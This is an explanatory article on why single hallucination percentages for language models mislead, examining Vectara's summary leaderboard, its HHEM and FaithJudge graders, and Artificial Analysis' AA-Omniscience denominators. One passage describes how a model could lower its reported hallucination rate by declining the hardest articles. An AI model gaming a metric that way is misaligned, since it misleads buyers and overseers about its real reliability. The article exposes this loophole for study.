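# Why headline error rates for language models mislead buyers and regulators

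## What goes into an error rate for a language model

A language model writes text in reply to a prompt, and some of that text is wrong. Developers, testing companies and journalists often sum up how often this happens in one percentage, such as "hallucinates 4% of the time". A headline rate is a figure like this, quoted for a model or product without the conditions of the measurement. Buyers use headline rates to choose between products, but an error rate applies only to a particular set of tasks, prompts and settings, and to a particular way of counting errors. The same model can have a very different rate under other conditions.

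Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek have performed very differently on different tests. In late 2025 its V3.2 model ranked near the top of a leaderboard for document summaries run by Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software. Its hallucination rate was not far above the leader's 3.3%. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash, which had better benchmark results than its previous flagship. Yet V4.1 Flash has a net score of −5 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to the company's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)*. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a score below zero means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

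Those are two different models, so differences between them could explain part of the gap. A University of Hong Kong ranking avoids this problem by scoring each model separately on two kinds of hallucination, with higher scores being better. OpenAI's o3 scored 100 for "faithful" hallucination and 49 for "factual" hallucination, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 80 and 49. Quoting either of o3's scores alone would be accurate, but the two give very different impressions of the model.

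### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact even though it is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. The term covers two different failures. An answer fails on factuality if it is false, whatever document the user supplied, and on faithfulness if it says anything that a supplied document does not support.

Whether a summary is faithful to its source is a separate question from whether it is true. Suppose a company report gives the wrong year for a merger. A summary that repeats the wrong year is faithful to the report but false. If the summary silently corrects the year, a strict test of faithfulness counts the correction as an error. Vectara applies a test of this sort, prompting the model to use only the passage and not its own knowledge. But the company describes its leaderboard as a tool for tracking "factuality", and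 a reader who took that word literally would expect the rate to include errors that the test doesn't measure. Each benchmark defines hallucination slightly differently, so an error rate has to be reported with the definition it uses.

An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. It is neither a correct answer nor a hallucination, and testers disagree about how to count it. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it argued that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones push models, and the labs training them, to attempt every question. Its own net score therefore subtracts points for wrong answers and neither adds nor subtracts points for abstentions. "I don't know" is usually much better for a lawyer or a nurse than a confident invention, but it is still a kind of failure for someone who needed the answer.

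Finally, a person or program, called the grader, has to decide which answers are wrong. In large tests, the grader is nearly always a program.

### Tasks and prompts

Anyone who publishes an error rate has made seven choices, whether or not they recorded them: the mix of tasks, the prompts, the system setup, the unit counted, the denominator, the grader, and whether a trivial error counts as much as a dangerous one.

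The task mix is the share of each kind of task in a test or in real use. Its effect is simple arithmetic. The overall error rate is the sum, over all the tasks, of each task's share multiplied by the error rate on that task:

overall rate = (share of task 1 × error rate on task 1) + (share of task 2 × error rate on task 2) + …

Imagine a model that gets 2% of summaries wrong and 30% of recall questions wrong. An office that uses it for 90 summaries in every 100 requests, and for recall questions the other 10 times, will see this:

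0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 30% = 1.8% + 3.0% = 4.8%

In another office half the requests are summaries and half are recall questions:

0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 30% = 1% + 15% = 16%

Both offices use the same model, but the error rate more than triples because the requests differ. In the first office, recall questions make up a tenth of the work and produce well over half of the mistakes. The 4.8% average is correct, but it isn't the error rate for either task.

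A benchmark has a task mix too, which its makers chose. The overall score in the HKU ranking is, to within rounding, the average of two hallucination scores, one for faithfulness and one for factuality. On that average, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus in "thinking" mode beats o3 by 83 to 75. If faithfulness makes up 90% of what matters to an office, Claude's 92 for faithfulness and 73 for factuality come to about 90, while o3's 100 and 49 come to about 95. Changing the mix can therefore change which model a buyer should pick, as well as how many errors to expect.

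Two tests of the same task can still differ in their prompt distribution, meaning how the testers chose the prompts and therefore which prompts the test represents. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2025 that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly "when given a difficult question". That qualifier matters because most of what people ask a chatbot is presumably easier than a question written to find the limits of its knowledge, so a rate measured on hard questions will overstate how often those people meet an error. The rate may be accurate for a specialist who only turns to the model when stuck.

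Test makers also change their prompts over time. For *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of its test, Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models' scores fell, which the company says reflects the new question set, not a decline in the models. Vectara's switch to longer and harder articles likewise raised the hallucination rates on its leaderboard.

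The tests are still reliable in the ordinary sense, since more questions of the same kind would evidently give much the same result. When Artificial Analysis compared the public and private parts of its question set across 86 models, the scores had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. But a bank's or a hospital's questions are of a different kind, and a stable test score doesn't measure how often a model will get those wrong.

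### The system under test

A deployment is a model together with its instructions, tools, documents and users for one purpose, and each of those parts can change the error rate. Giving the model something to read probably changes it most. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, so that the model can answer from them instead of from memory. This makes the task closer to summarizing than to recall. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) notes that models given the right context still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text. A buyer can therefore learn little about a model with search from the error rate of the same model alone, or vice versa.

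Many current models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. On AA-Omniscience, this setting makes a modest difference among the highest-scoring models. Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting and 77% two settings lower. The effect may be larger for other models and tasks, so a published error rate should include the setting used, because a buyer who runs a cheaper setting may not get the published rate.

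An error rate also depends on which build of the model was tested. Five weeks after V4.1 Flash came out, DeepSeek released an updated build, V4.1-Flash-1017. Osawa, in *DeepSeek's Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*, calls the update a significant improvement that brought the model closer to the frontier. The original September build scores 39 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. Artificial Analysis' page *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists a score of 45 for the October build at the same reasoning setting. The index doesn't measure error rate, but a six-point change is large enough that nobody should assume the error rate stayed the same.

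A vendor can even switch customers to a different model without the customers doing anything. DeepSeek announced that from September 14, 2026 it would send every request addressed to its older V4-Pro model to V4.1 Flash, until a new Pro model came out. If a company had tested V4-Pro in August and left its software alone, by the middle of September the error rate it had measured was for a model it no longer used.

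### Claims, answers and denominators

An error rate is a fraction, and the testers choose both its numerator and its denominator. The numerator is a count of errors, and the unit counted can be a claim, an answer, a conversation or a finished document. Each choice is reasonable, but they give very different numbers.

Suppose 1% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. If an answer makes 20 claims, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. About 18% of such answers therefore contain at least one error. The same model has an error rate of 1% when we count claims and 18% when we count answers.

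The share of answers that contain an error depends heavily on answer length. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 5% of answers with 5 claims would contain an error, compared with about 45% of answers with 60 claims. A test that counts whole answers therefore favors models that give shorter answers, even when the error rate per claim is the same. Vectara, which gives one verdict per summary, publishes the average length of each model's summaries beside its hallucination rate, and these lengths are worth checking before comparing two models.

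Errors in an answer are often not independent. A model that misreads the first paragraph of a contract may also get everything that follows wrong. For a given claim-level error rate, this clustering means that fewer answers contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. If each answer makes 20 claims and 1% of all claims are wrong, the share of answers with an error can range from 1%, when every claim in a bad answer is wrong, to 20%, when no answer contains more than one error. A buyer can't work out where a product falls in that range from the claim-level rate alone, so someone has to count the answers that contain errors.

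Testers commonly use one of three denominators for an error rate. The first is all the questions they asked. The second is only the questions the model attempted, which leaves out abstentions. Vectara does this by computing its rate only over articles that the model actually summarised. The third is the questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis uses this denominator for its hallucination rate, which is the share of those questions where the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. This rate describes how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but it is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong.

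### Who grades, and what the errors cost

Graders also make mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real errors it catches, and its specificity is the share of sound answers it passes. Low sensitivity makes a model look better than it is, and low specificity makes it look worse. The published error rate includes the effects of these mistakes unless someone checks a sample by hand and corrects for them.

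How much the choice of grader matters depends on what it has to judge. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and changed the graders of two other tests at the same time. It picked the new grader for its strong agreement with human judgment. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. These small changes are only partly reassuring, because the index blends many tests, which would dampen a larger shift in any one of them, and because checking a short factual answer against a known correct one is about the easiest job for a grader. Deciding whether a sentence in a summary goes beyond its source is harder, and automatic detectors disagree on the subtle cases.

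Graders usually give a yes-or-no verdict, so the error rate leaves out severity, meaning how much harm an error could do if someone relied on it. Vectara's articles include sport as well as medicine, and a summary that names the wrong goalscorer counts the same as one that gives the wrong dose of a drug. Two products can both have an error rate of 3% even if one makes mostly harmless errors and the other mostly dangerous ones.

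Some tests take account of how serious an error is. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has a benchmark of legal tasks. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, work that contains a "material" hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule disregards trivial slips but fails a whole document for one serious invention, much as a supervising partner might. It also makes grading harder, because someone must decide what is material.

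### Why people want one number

There are good reasons to ask for a single percentage despite the many choices behind it, and one is cost. Artificial Analysis spent $477 to run its whole Intelligence Index on V4.1 Flash. Paying doctors or lawyers to read a few thousand answers would cost far more, and a small business choosing a chatbot won't do it.

A shared test lets buyers compare models, which they could not do if every vendor tested its own product in its own way. Vectara gives every model the same articles and prompt and grades the results with the same program, so a difference between two models on its leaderboard mostly reflects the models. Someone who needs summaries of similar articles can learn from the ranking, even if the error rate in their own office is higher or lower. Public rankings also put some pressure on developers, which was part of the case for penalising wrong guesses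 on AA-Omniscience.

A single error rate is easy to put in a contract. A clause that caps errors at 5% is short, both sides can negotiate over it, and an auditor can later check whether the vendor complied. Regulators who want companies to declare how accurate their products are have a similar need for a single number. But the clause has to state the unit, such as claims or answers. If a vendor promises a 1% error rate per claim and the customer reads it as 1% of answers, the vendor may expect eighteen times as many bad answers as the customer does.

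## Vectara's leaderboard: new documents, new rates for the same models

In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on Vectara's leaderboard for document summaries. In November Vectara replaced the test, and GPT-5's rate rose above 10%, at least seven times as high. The new test used longer and harder documents, a different prompt, a different denominator for the rate, and a different program to grade the summaries, so the increase doesn't mean the model got worse.

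### From a passage to a percentage

In each test, the model receives a passage and a fixed prompt. Under the current prompt, it must write a concise, factual summary that uses only the passage, makes no inferences, and is at most 20% of the passage's length. If the passage is unreadable or has too little content, the model should reply with a set sentence that it can't summarize the text.

Vectara then scores the summary with a classifier called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model). HHEM compares the summary with the passage and gives it a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better-supported summaries. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary that scores 0.49 counts the same as one that scores 0.02.

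HHEM tests faithfulness, not factuality, though descriptions of it sometimes blur the two. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which is maintained for policymakers and companies, lists the HHEM score as a measure of "unsupported or false statements", but HHEM tests only for unsupported ones.

Vectara excludes refusals when it calculates hallucination rates, so it also reports an answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarized. Otherwise a model could lower its hallucination rate unnoticed by declining the hardest articles. Suppose a model would get 10 of 100 summaries wrong, but it declines to write 5 of those 10. Its answer rate is 95%, and its hallucination rate drops from 10% to 5 in 95, or about 5.3%. Vectara points out this loophole, and it left models with answer rates below 95% out of its launch chart of the top 25. A model can still gain a lot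 within that limit if, as in this example, it would have gotten every declined article wrong.

The old leaderboard scored every model on the same documents. According to the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the company sent 1,000 documents to every model but calculated the rates from only 831, excluding any that at least one model had rejected. In the new test, each model's rate covers whichever articles that model summarized.

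### Why Vectara replaced the test

The old documents were short and came mostly from CNN and the Daily Mail. Tamber and colleagues report that half had no more than about 217 words and a quarter had no more than 42, which is two or three sentences. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some were traps, such as passages that mixed facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. But by 2025 most good models could summarize nearly all of the documents without HHEM finding a fault.

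Vectara redesigned the leaderboard mainly because the top models' rates had become close. In August 2025, the best 25 models all had rates between 0.6% and 1.9%. On 831 documents, that range runs from about 5 bad summaries to about 16.

Journalists reported differences much smaller than that. In the week after GPT-5's release, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gave rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o, a difference of roughly one summary. The headline also called Grok, xAI's model, "the king of making stuff up", based on Grok 4's rate of 4.8%. But the 1.4% was for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. At the minimal setting, GPT-5's rate on the same leaderboard was 4.9%, slightly worse than Grok 4's.

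Small differences between models are more meaningful on a larger test. A confidence interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample. On the old test, GPT-5 produced a dozen or so bad summaries out of 831, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 2.5%. More than 30 other models had measured rates in that range. The new test has 7,731 articles, so a measured rate of 3.3% has an interval of roughly 2.9% to 3.7%.

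The new articles are also longer, at up to 32,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process). The software vendor DEV.co gives the range as 50 to 24,000 words on its *hallucination leaderboard* page. The articles cover ten subjects: technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a news article about the writer's panic attacks, and its high-complexity example is a passage from a chip's reference manual explaining which pins determine how the device starts up. Vectara published the old articles but keeps the new ones private, which should make it harder for developers to train a model on the test.

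### The same models on both tests

Vectara re-tested many of the models from the old leaderboard. These are some of the rates before and after the switch, with two models that came out too late for the old test:

| Model | Old test, August 2025 | New test, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
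| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (R1-0528) | above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

The new test reordered the models too much to be only a harder version of the old one. On the old test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had twice the hallucination rate of GPT-5 at high reasoning and ranked below 43 other entries. On the new test it came first, and GPT-5's rate was at least three times as high. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro didn't make the top 25. A buyer who had picked GPT-5 over Flash-Lite in August for its lower hallucination rate would have had reason to pick Flash-Lite in November.

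These are all 2025 models, and the rates are the ones Vectara published at launch. Vectara has added models since then, and it updated the leaderboard as recently as May 2026, according to DEV.co.

The average also hides differences within the new test. When Vectara split the articles into ten groups by length, hallucination rates generally rose with length. Models did consistently worse on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones. Rates also varied by subject, in a broadly similar pattern across models. An office that summarizes only simple news should therefore expect a lower rate than the headline figure.

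Some of the effect of length may come from grading whole summaries instead of single claims, because longer articles can have longer summaries. The prompt allows up to 100 words for a 500-word article and up to 4,000 words for a 20,000-word one.

Vectara says it expected the higher rates because the new articles are longer and more challenging. The breakdowns support this, since they compare articles under the same prompt and grader. But they don't show that the documents account for the whole increase between August and November, because the prompt and grader also changed. The old prompt had no length limit and no explicit ban on inference, and the old test used HHEM-2.1 as its grader, while the new one uses HHEM-2.3.

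### What a new grader can do on its own

The history of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* shows how much a change of grader matters. The first edition used HHEM-1.0. In the November 2023 copy, GPT-4 had a rate of 3.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 3.5%, and Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, 5.6%. By August 2025, after the move to HHEM-2.1, the rates were 1.8% for GPT-4, 1.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 11.3% for Llama 2 7B.

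The summaries in both editions are almost certainly the same, since each of the three models' answer rate and average summary length match to the decimal place. The new grader nearly halved the hallucination rates of the two OpenAI models and doubled the rate of Meta's. Llama 2 7B's rate went from less than twice GPT-4's to six times GPT-4's.

At least one of the two graders, and perhaps both, must have been badly wrong about some of these models. Measuring a grader's accuracy requires comparing its judgments with those of human readers.

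### HHEM against human readers

Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard. It sells HHEM and the Vectara Hallucination Corrector, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both to anyone who needs to reduce hallucinations. High rates for well-known models help advertise these products. On the old leaderboard, Vectara also used its own grader to rank its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which came fifth with a rate of 0.9%. However, Vectara's researchers and their academic colleagues published much of the most damaging evidence about HHEM themselves.

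For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues collected 750 summaries, written by ten models, of 75 passages from the old leaderboard. Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported parts using three labels. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither in it nor true. A "benign" one goes beyond the passage but agrees with common knowledge, so a reader might welcome it. "Questionable" covers cases where reasonable people could disagree about whether there is a hallucination.

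The researchers then measured how well automatic detectors matched the human judgments, using balanced accuracy. This is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so tossing a coin would score 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55%. The best detector, which uses GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim, scored 62%.

Those scores are worse than HHEM would get on ordinary summaries, because the researchers deliberately picked passages on which detectors disagreed, and the open version of HHEM-2.1 was one of those detectors. Tamber and colleagues tried the open version on three other sets of human-labeled summaries, where its balanced accuracy ranged from 64% to 77%. It did best on a set written by systems from before ChatGPT, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot. These results don't show how accurate HHEM-2.3 is, but a grader with accuracy in that range could report a 2% rate when the true rate is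 very different.

HHEM's mistakes on the old test were probably mostly missed hallucinations. If it flagged only 5 or 6 of 831 summaries for the best models, it can't have raised many false alarms about them. FaithBench found a similar pattern. For nine of the 13 detectors it examined, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector missed.

A grader that misses errors could still rank models correctly if it missed about the same share for each. Bao and colleagues found that the human ranking of their ten models generally agreed with Vectara's. Tamber and colleagues' later comparison was less favorable. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the old leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order to the human labels, while random ordering would reverse about 22. For example, the August 2025 leaderboard has Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B at 2.8% and Meta's much larger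 Llama 3.1 70B at 5.0%, but on the FaithBench passages, people found unwanted hallucinations in 73% of Qwen's summaries and 48% of Llama's.

### FaithJudge and its higher rates

Tamber and colleagues built a replacement grader called FaithJudge, which uses a general language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Before grading a new summary of an article, the model receives other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have already marked and explained the hallucinations. It can then check for the mistakes that models tend to make on that article.

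With nine marked examples per article, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy on the clear-cut FaithBench cases was 84%, compared with at most 69% for the same model without the examples. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries that people had labeled unwanted (81% sensitivity), so it still missed nearly a fifth of the clear hallucinations. It passed 176 of the 203 summaries that people had found fully consistent (87% specificity). Extending it takes a lot of human work, because people first have to annotate several summaries of every new article.

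FaithJudge can be strict. Grok 3 summarized a news report about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The report called one of the plant's products "reportedly carcinogenic", but the summary dropped "reportedly". The report mentioned "no reports" of casualties in an earlier explosion, but the summary said there were no casualties. FaithJudge failed the summary for these and one other change. Tamber and colleagues call the missing "reportedly" small but critical because, as far as they know, there is too little evidence that the chemical causes cancer.

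FaithJudge's rates are far higher than HHEM's for the same models. The HHEM rates below are from the old leaderboard, and the others are from Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025). RAGTruth is another set of human-labeled texts. It includes news summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The overall FaithJudge rate combines all three RAGTruth tasks with the FaithBench summaries.

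| Model | HHEM | FaithJudge, overall | FaithJudge, FaithBench summaries | FaithJudge, RAGTruth summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 10.2% | 29.2% | 6.7% |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.8% | 12.5% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 14.9% | 44.4% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 38.6% | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.4% | 44.4% | 8.7% |
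| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.0% | 38.9% | 14.7% |

These columns differ in more than the grader. The FaithBench passages are unusually hard, and the researchers dropped RAGTruth sources for which people had found no hallucination in any model's response. FaithJudge also counts a response as a hallucination if it is invalid, for example because it doesn't meaningfully summarize the article.

But the choice of documents can't explain the whole difference in rates, because the FaithBench passages come from the old leaderboard. FaithJudge flagged 21 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 72 summaries of these passages, while HHEM's 0.7% amounts to about 6 bad summaries in the full set of 831. With a specificity of 87%, FaithJudge would wrongly flag about ten of 72 summaries if all were sound. Subtracting all ten still leaves 11 hallucinations in less than a tenth of the documents, nearly twice as many as HHEM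 found in the full set. The two tests used slightly different prompts, so the summaries aren't identical, but that seems unlikely to account for the gap.

FaithJudge's own rates depend heavily on which model does the judging. Tamber and colleagues used three models as judges. Of o3-mini's 511 responses, o3-mini itself marked 64 (12.5%) as hallucinated, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash marked 29 (5.7%), and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick marked 94 (18.4%). The ranking of the three models was more stable than the rates, as all three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last and differed only on which of the other two was better.

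The FaithJudge results also undercut Vectara's claim, made for its old leaderboard, that summarizing is a good indicator of a model's accuracy in RAG systems generally. Llama 3.1 8B had similar rates for RAGTruth's summaries and questions, about 13% and 12%, but its rate was 51% when it had to describe a business from structured data. A company that used this model to write product listings from a database would get little guidance from its record on news summaries.

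### How far people agree

All of these comparisons treat the human labels as correct. The people who labeled the FaithBench summaries often disagreed at first, and in some batches their independent judgments agreed no better than chance. They then discussed their differences, but could keep their original labels if they were confident. After that, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.75 for summaries labeled either consistent or unwanted, and between 0.58 and 0.68 with the borderline labels included.

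How to treat the borderline cases is partly a matter of taste, and the choice changes the rates a great deal. On the FaithBench passages, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 40% counting only unwanted hallucinations, 53% with questionable ones added, and 67% with benign ones added too. Under the same change, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 48% to 83% and its rank fell from joint third to seventh, largely because it added so many benign details. Using the same labels, someone who wants helpful background in a summary could reasonably choose a different model from someone who needs a strict record of a document.

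People also miss errors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined SummEval and QAGS-C, two older sets of expert-labeled summaries used to test hallucination detectors. It had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check every summary and quote any part that the source didn't support. Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label didn't all agree, including all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

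When both models' labels differed from the original, the reviewers usually chose the models' label, in 15 of 21 cases for QAGS-C and 55 of 63 for SummEval. These changes raised the share of summaries labeled as hallucinated from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval. The SummEval share rose even though the original rule was already strict, with a summary passing only if all three experts gave it full marks for consistency.

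But the study's design probably favored the models. Both reviewers had co-written the paper, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, which could have persuaded them of errors they wouldn't have noticed or objected to on their own. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a vote among five labels decided the result, and two of those labels came from the models. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the original label and both models had agreed, so any error they all missed remains.

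Even taken at face value, Atasoy and colleagues' corrections are too small to suggest that errors in the human labels were the main reason HHEM did poorly on FaithBench. But the corrections moved the hallucination rates by about two points in one set and four in the other, both more than the 1.3 points that separated first place from 25th on Vectara's old leaderboard.

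## AA-Omniscience: a 4 percent rate and what it is a percentage of

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The figure comes from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall. Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to get right, not by the number it answered. So of the questions Carbon failed to get right, it answered about one in 24 wrongly, and it declined or gave a partly correct answer to the rest.

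### Questions and grades

AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. One draft question asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, and GPT-5 narrowed this to a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they ran them on models from many labs to check that the set was hard enough.

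The model has to answer from memory, without documents, web search or other tools. Its instructions say to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A company's chatbot may well guess more if it has no such instruction.

Another language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect.

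Some of the grading rules are debatable. Under the launch instructions, a model that gives a software version as "1.5" when the reference answer is "1.5.0" is wrong, which counts as a hallucination. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, including the right one, the grader should mark the question as not attempted. The instructions are also inconsistent, since they require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure but list 1.75 as a correct answer for a height of 1.73 meters.

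### The three measures

Artificial Analysis calculates three measures from these grades:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions)

Accuracy measures how much a model can recall, and the hallucination rate measures how often it guesses wrongly when it can't. Because the hallucination rate excludes correct answers, learning more can raise a model's rate.

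Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is a partial example. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, and that its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives wrong answers on 23.8% of all questions for Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Fable 5. The hallucination rate therefore rose by nine points, while wrong answers as a share of all questions rose by less than two. Even if Fable 5.1 had given no more wrong answers than Fable 5, its hallucination rate would have risen to about 67% because it answered more questions correctly. The two models had the same net score because the extra right answers offset the extra wrong ones.

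### Two models and three denominators

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the current board, at 67, with an accuracy of 79% at its highest reasoning setting. It got 12% of all questions wrong, which is the difference between those two figures. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, so Fable 5.2 got about 2,370 right and 360 wrong. It abstained or was partially correct on the other 270.

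Cohere's Command A+ model behaves very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reports an accuracy of 9%, a net score of −4 and a "non-hallucination" score of 86%, which means a hallucination rate of 14%. That rate applies to the 91% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to a little under 13% of all questions.

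The table gives each model's wrong answers as a percentage of three different totals. "Attempted" means answered correctly or wrongly.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.2 | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12% | 13% |
| Questions attempted | 13% | 59% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 57% | 14% |

Fable 5.2 and Command A+ got about the same share of questions wrong. Fable 5.2 looks four times worse by the official hallucination rate because it answered most questions correctly and gave wrong answers to more than half of the rest. But when Command A+ answered, it was wrong more often than right.

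These percentages are approximate. Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, so Fable 5.2's hallucination rate could be between about 51% and 63%. Leaving partially correct answers out of the attempts makes little difference, since the published figures for Fable 5.1 imply that only about 2% of its answers were partially correct. The two models' scores also come from different versions of the test. Opper's *Command A+* page lists a more recent net score of −2.7 for Cohere's model. If its hallucination rate is still 14%, its accuracy is about 10%, and 56% of its attempts are wrong.

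In May Artificial Analysis wrote that Command A+ "hallucinates the least" of the models on the test and "knows its limits". That was correct by the test's definition. But if a lawyer read it and bought the model to answer difficult questions from memory, the model would often decline to answer, and most of the answers it did give would be wrong. The share of attempted answers that are wrong would be more useful to that lawyer.

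The official rate is more useful to someone building a system that searches the web whenever the model abstains, because a wrong guess would bypass the search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may be particularly suitable for such systems.

### How Gemini 4 Carbon got its headlines

Google announced Carbon on October 28, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 58% accuracy, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% for the model at the high reasoning setting. That hallucination rate was the second-lowest of any model, after the 4% of Google's previous flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had hallucination rates of 50%. The same day, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Carbon had a higher hallucination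 rate than Argon.

Six days later, the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as "the least likely to hallucinate". In Artificial Analysis' launch figures, Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. But the current board also includes Carbon at medium reasoning, where its rate is 4%, the lowest listed and equal to Argon's after rounding. The headline is therefore accurate for Carbon at medium reasoning, but not at every setting.

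Voss' article followed on November 13. Its 4.2% rate fits the medium reasoning setting, but Voss gives neither the setting nor the denominator. Voss also calls the model unreleased, although Google had made it generally available three days earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Some readers could already buy the model and run it at high reasoning, where the rate was 11%.

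The phrase "of the time" overstates how often Carbon was wrong on the test. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon therefore missed at most 55%, and since the rate is a percentage of those missed questions, it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of the whole test. The phrase also leaves out the roughly 37% of questions that Carbon, at high reasoning, declined to answer or got only partially correct.

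Voss also calls the 4.2% an "error floor for any production deployment", but a company might see far fewer errors if its staff ask easier questions or its model can look things up. It might also see more, for example if its instructions discourage the model from abstaining. The article sets the figure beside Vectara's rates for other models, which run from 3.3% to 7%, and calls summaries "the easy cases". Vectara's rates are shares of the summaries a model wrote, while Carbon's is a share of the questions it missed, so the comparison misleadingly suggests that Carbon answers expert questions from memory about as reliably as other models summarize articles.

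Other journalists have also had trouble with the denominator. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explained the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which, taken literally, would be 100% for every model.

### What moves the rate when the model stays the same

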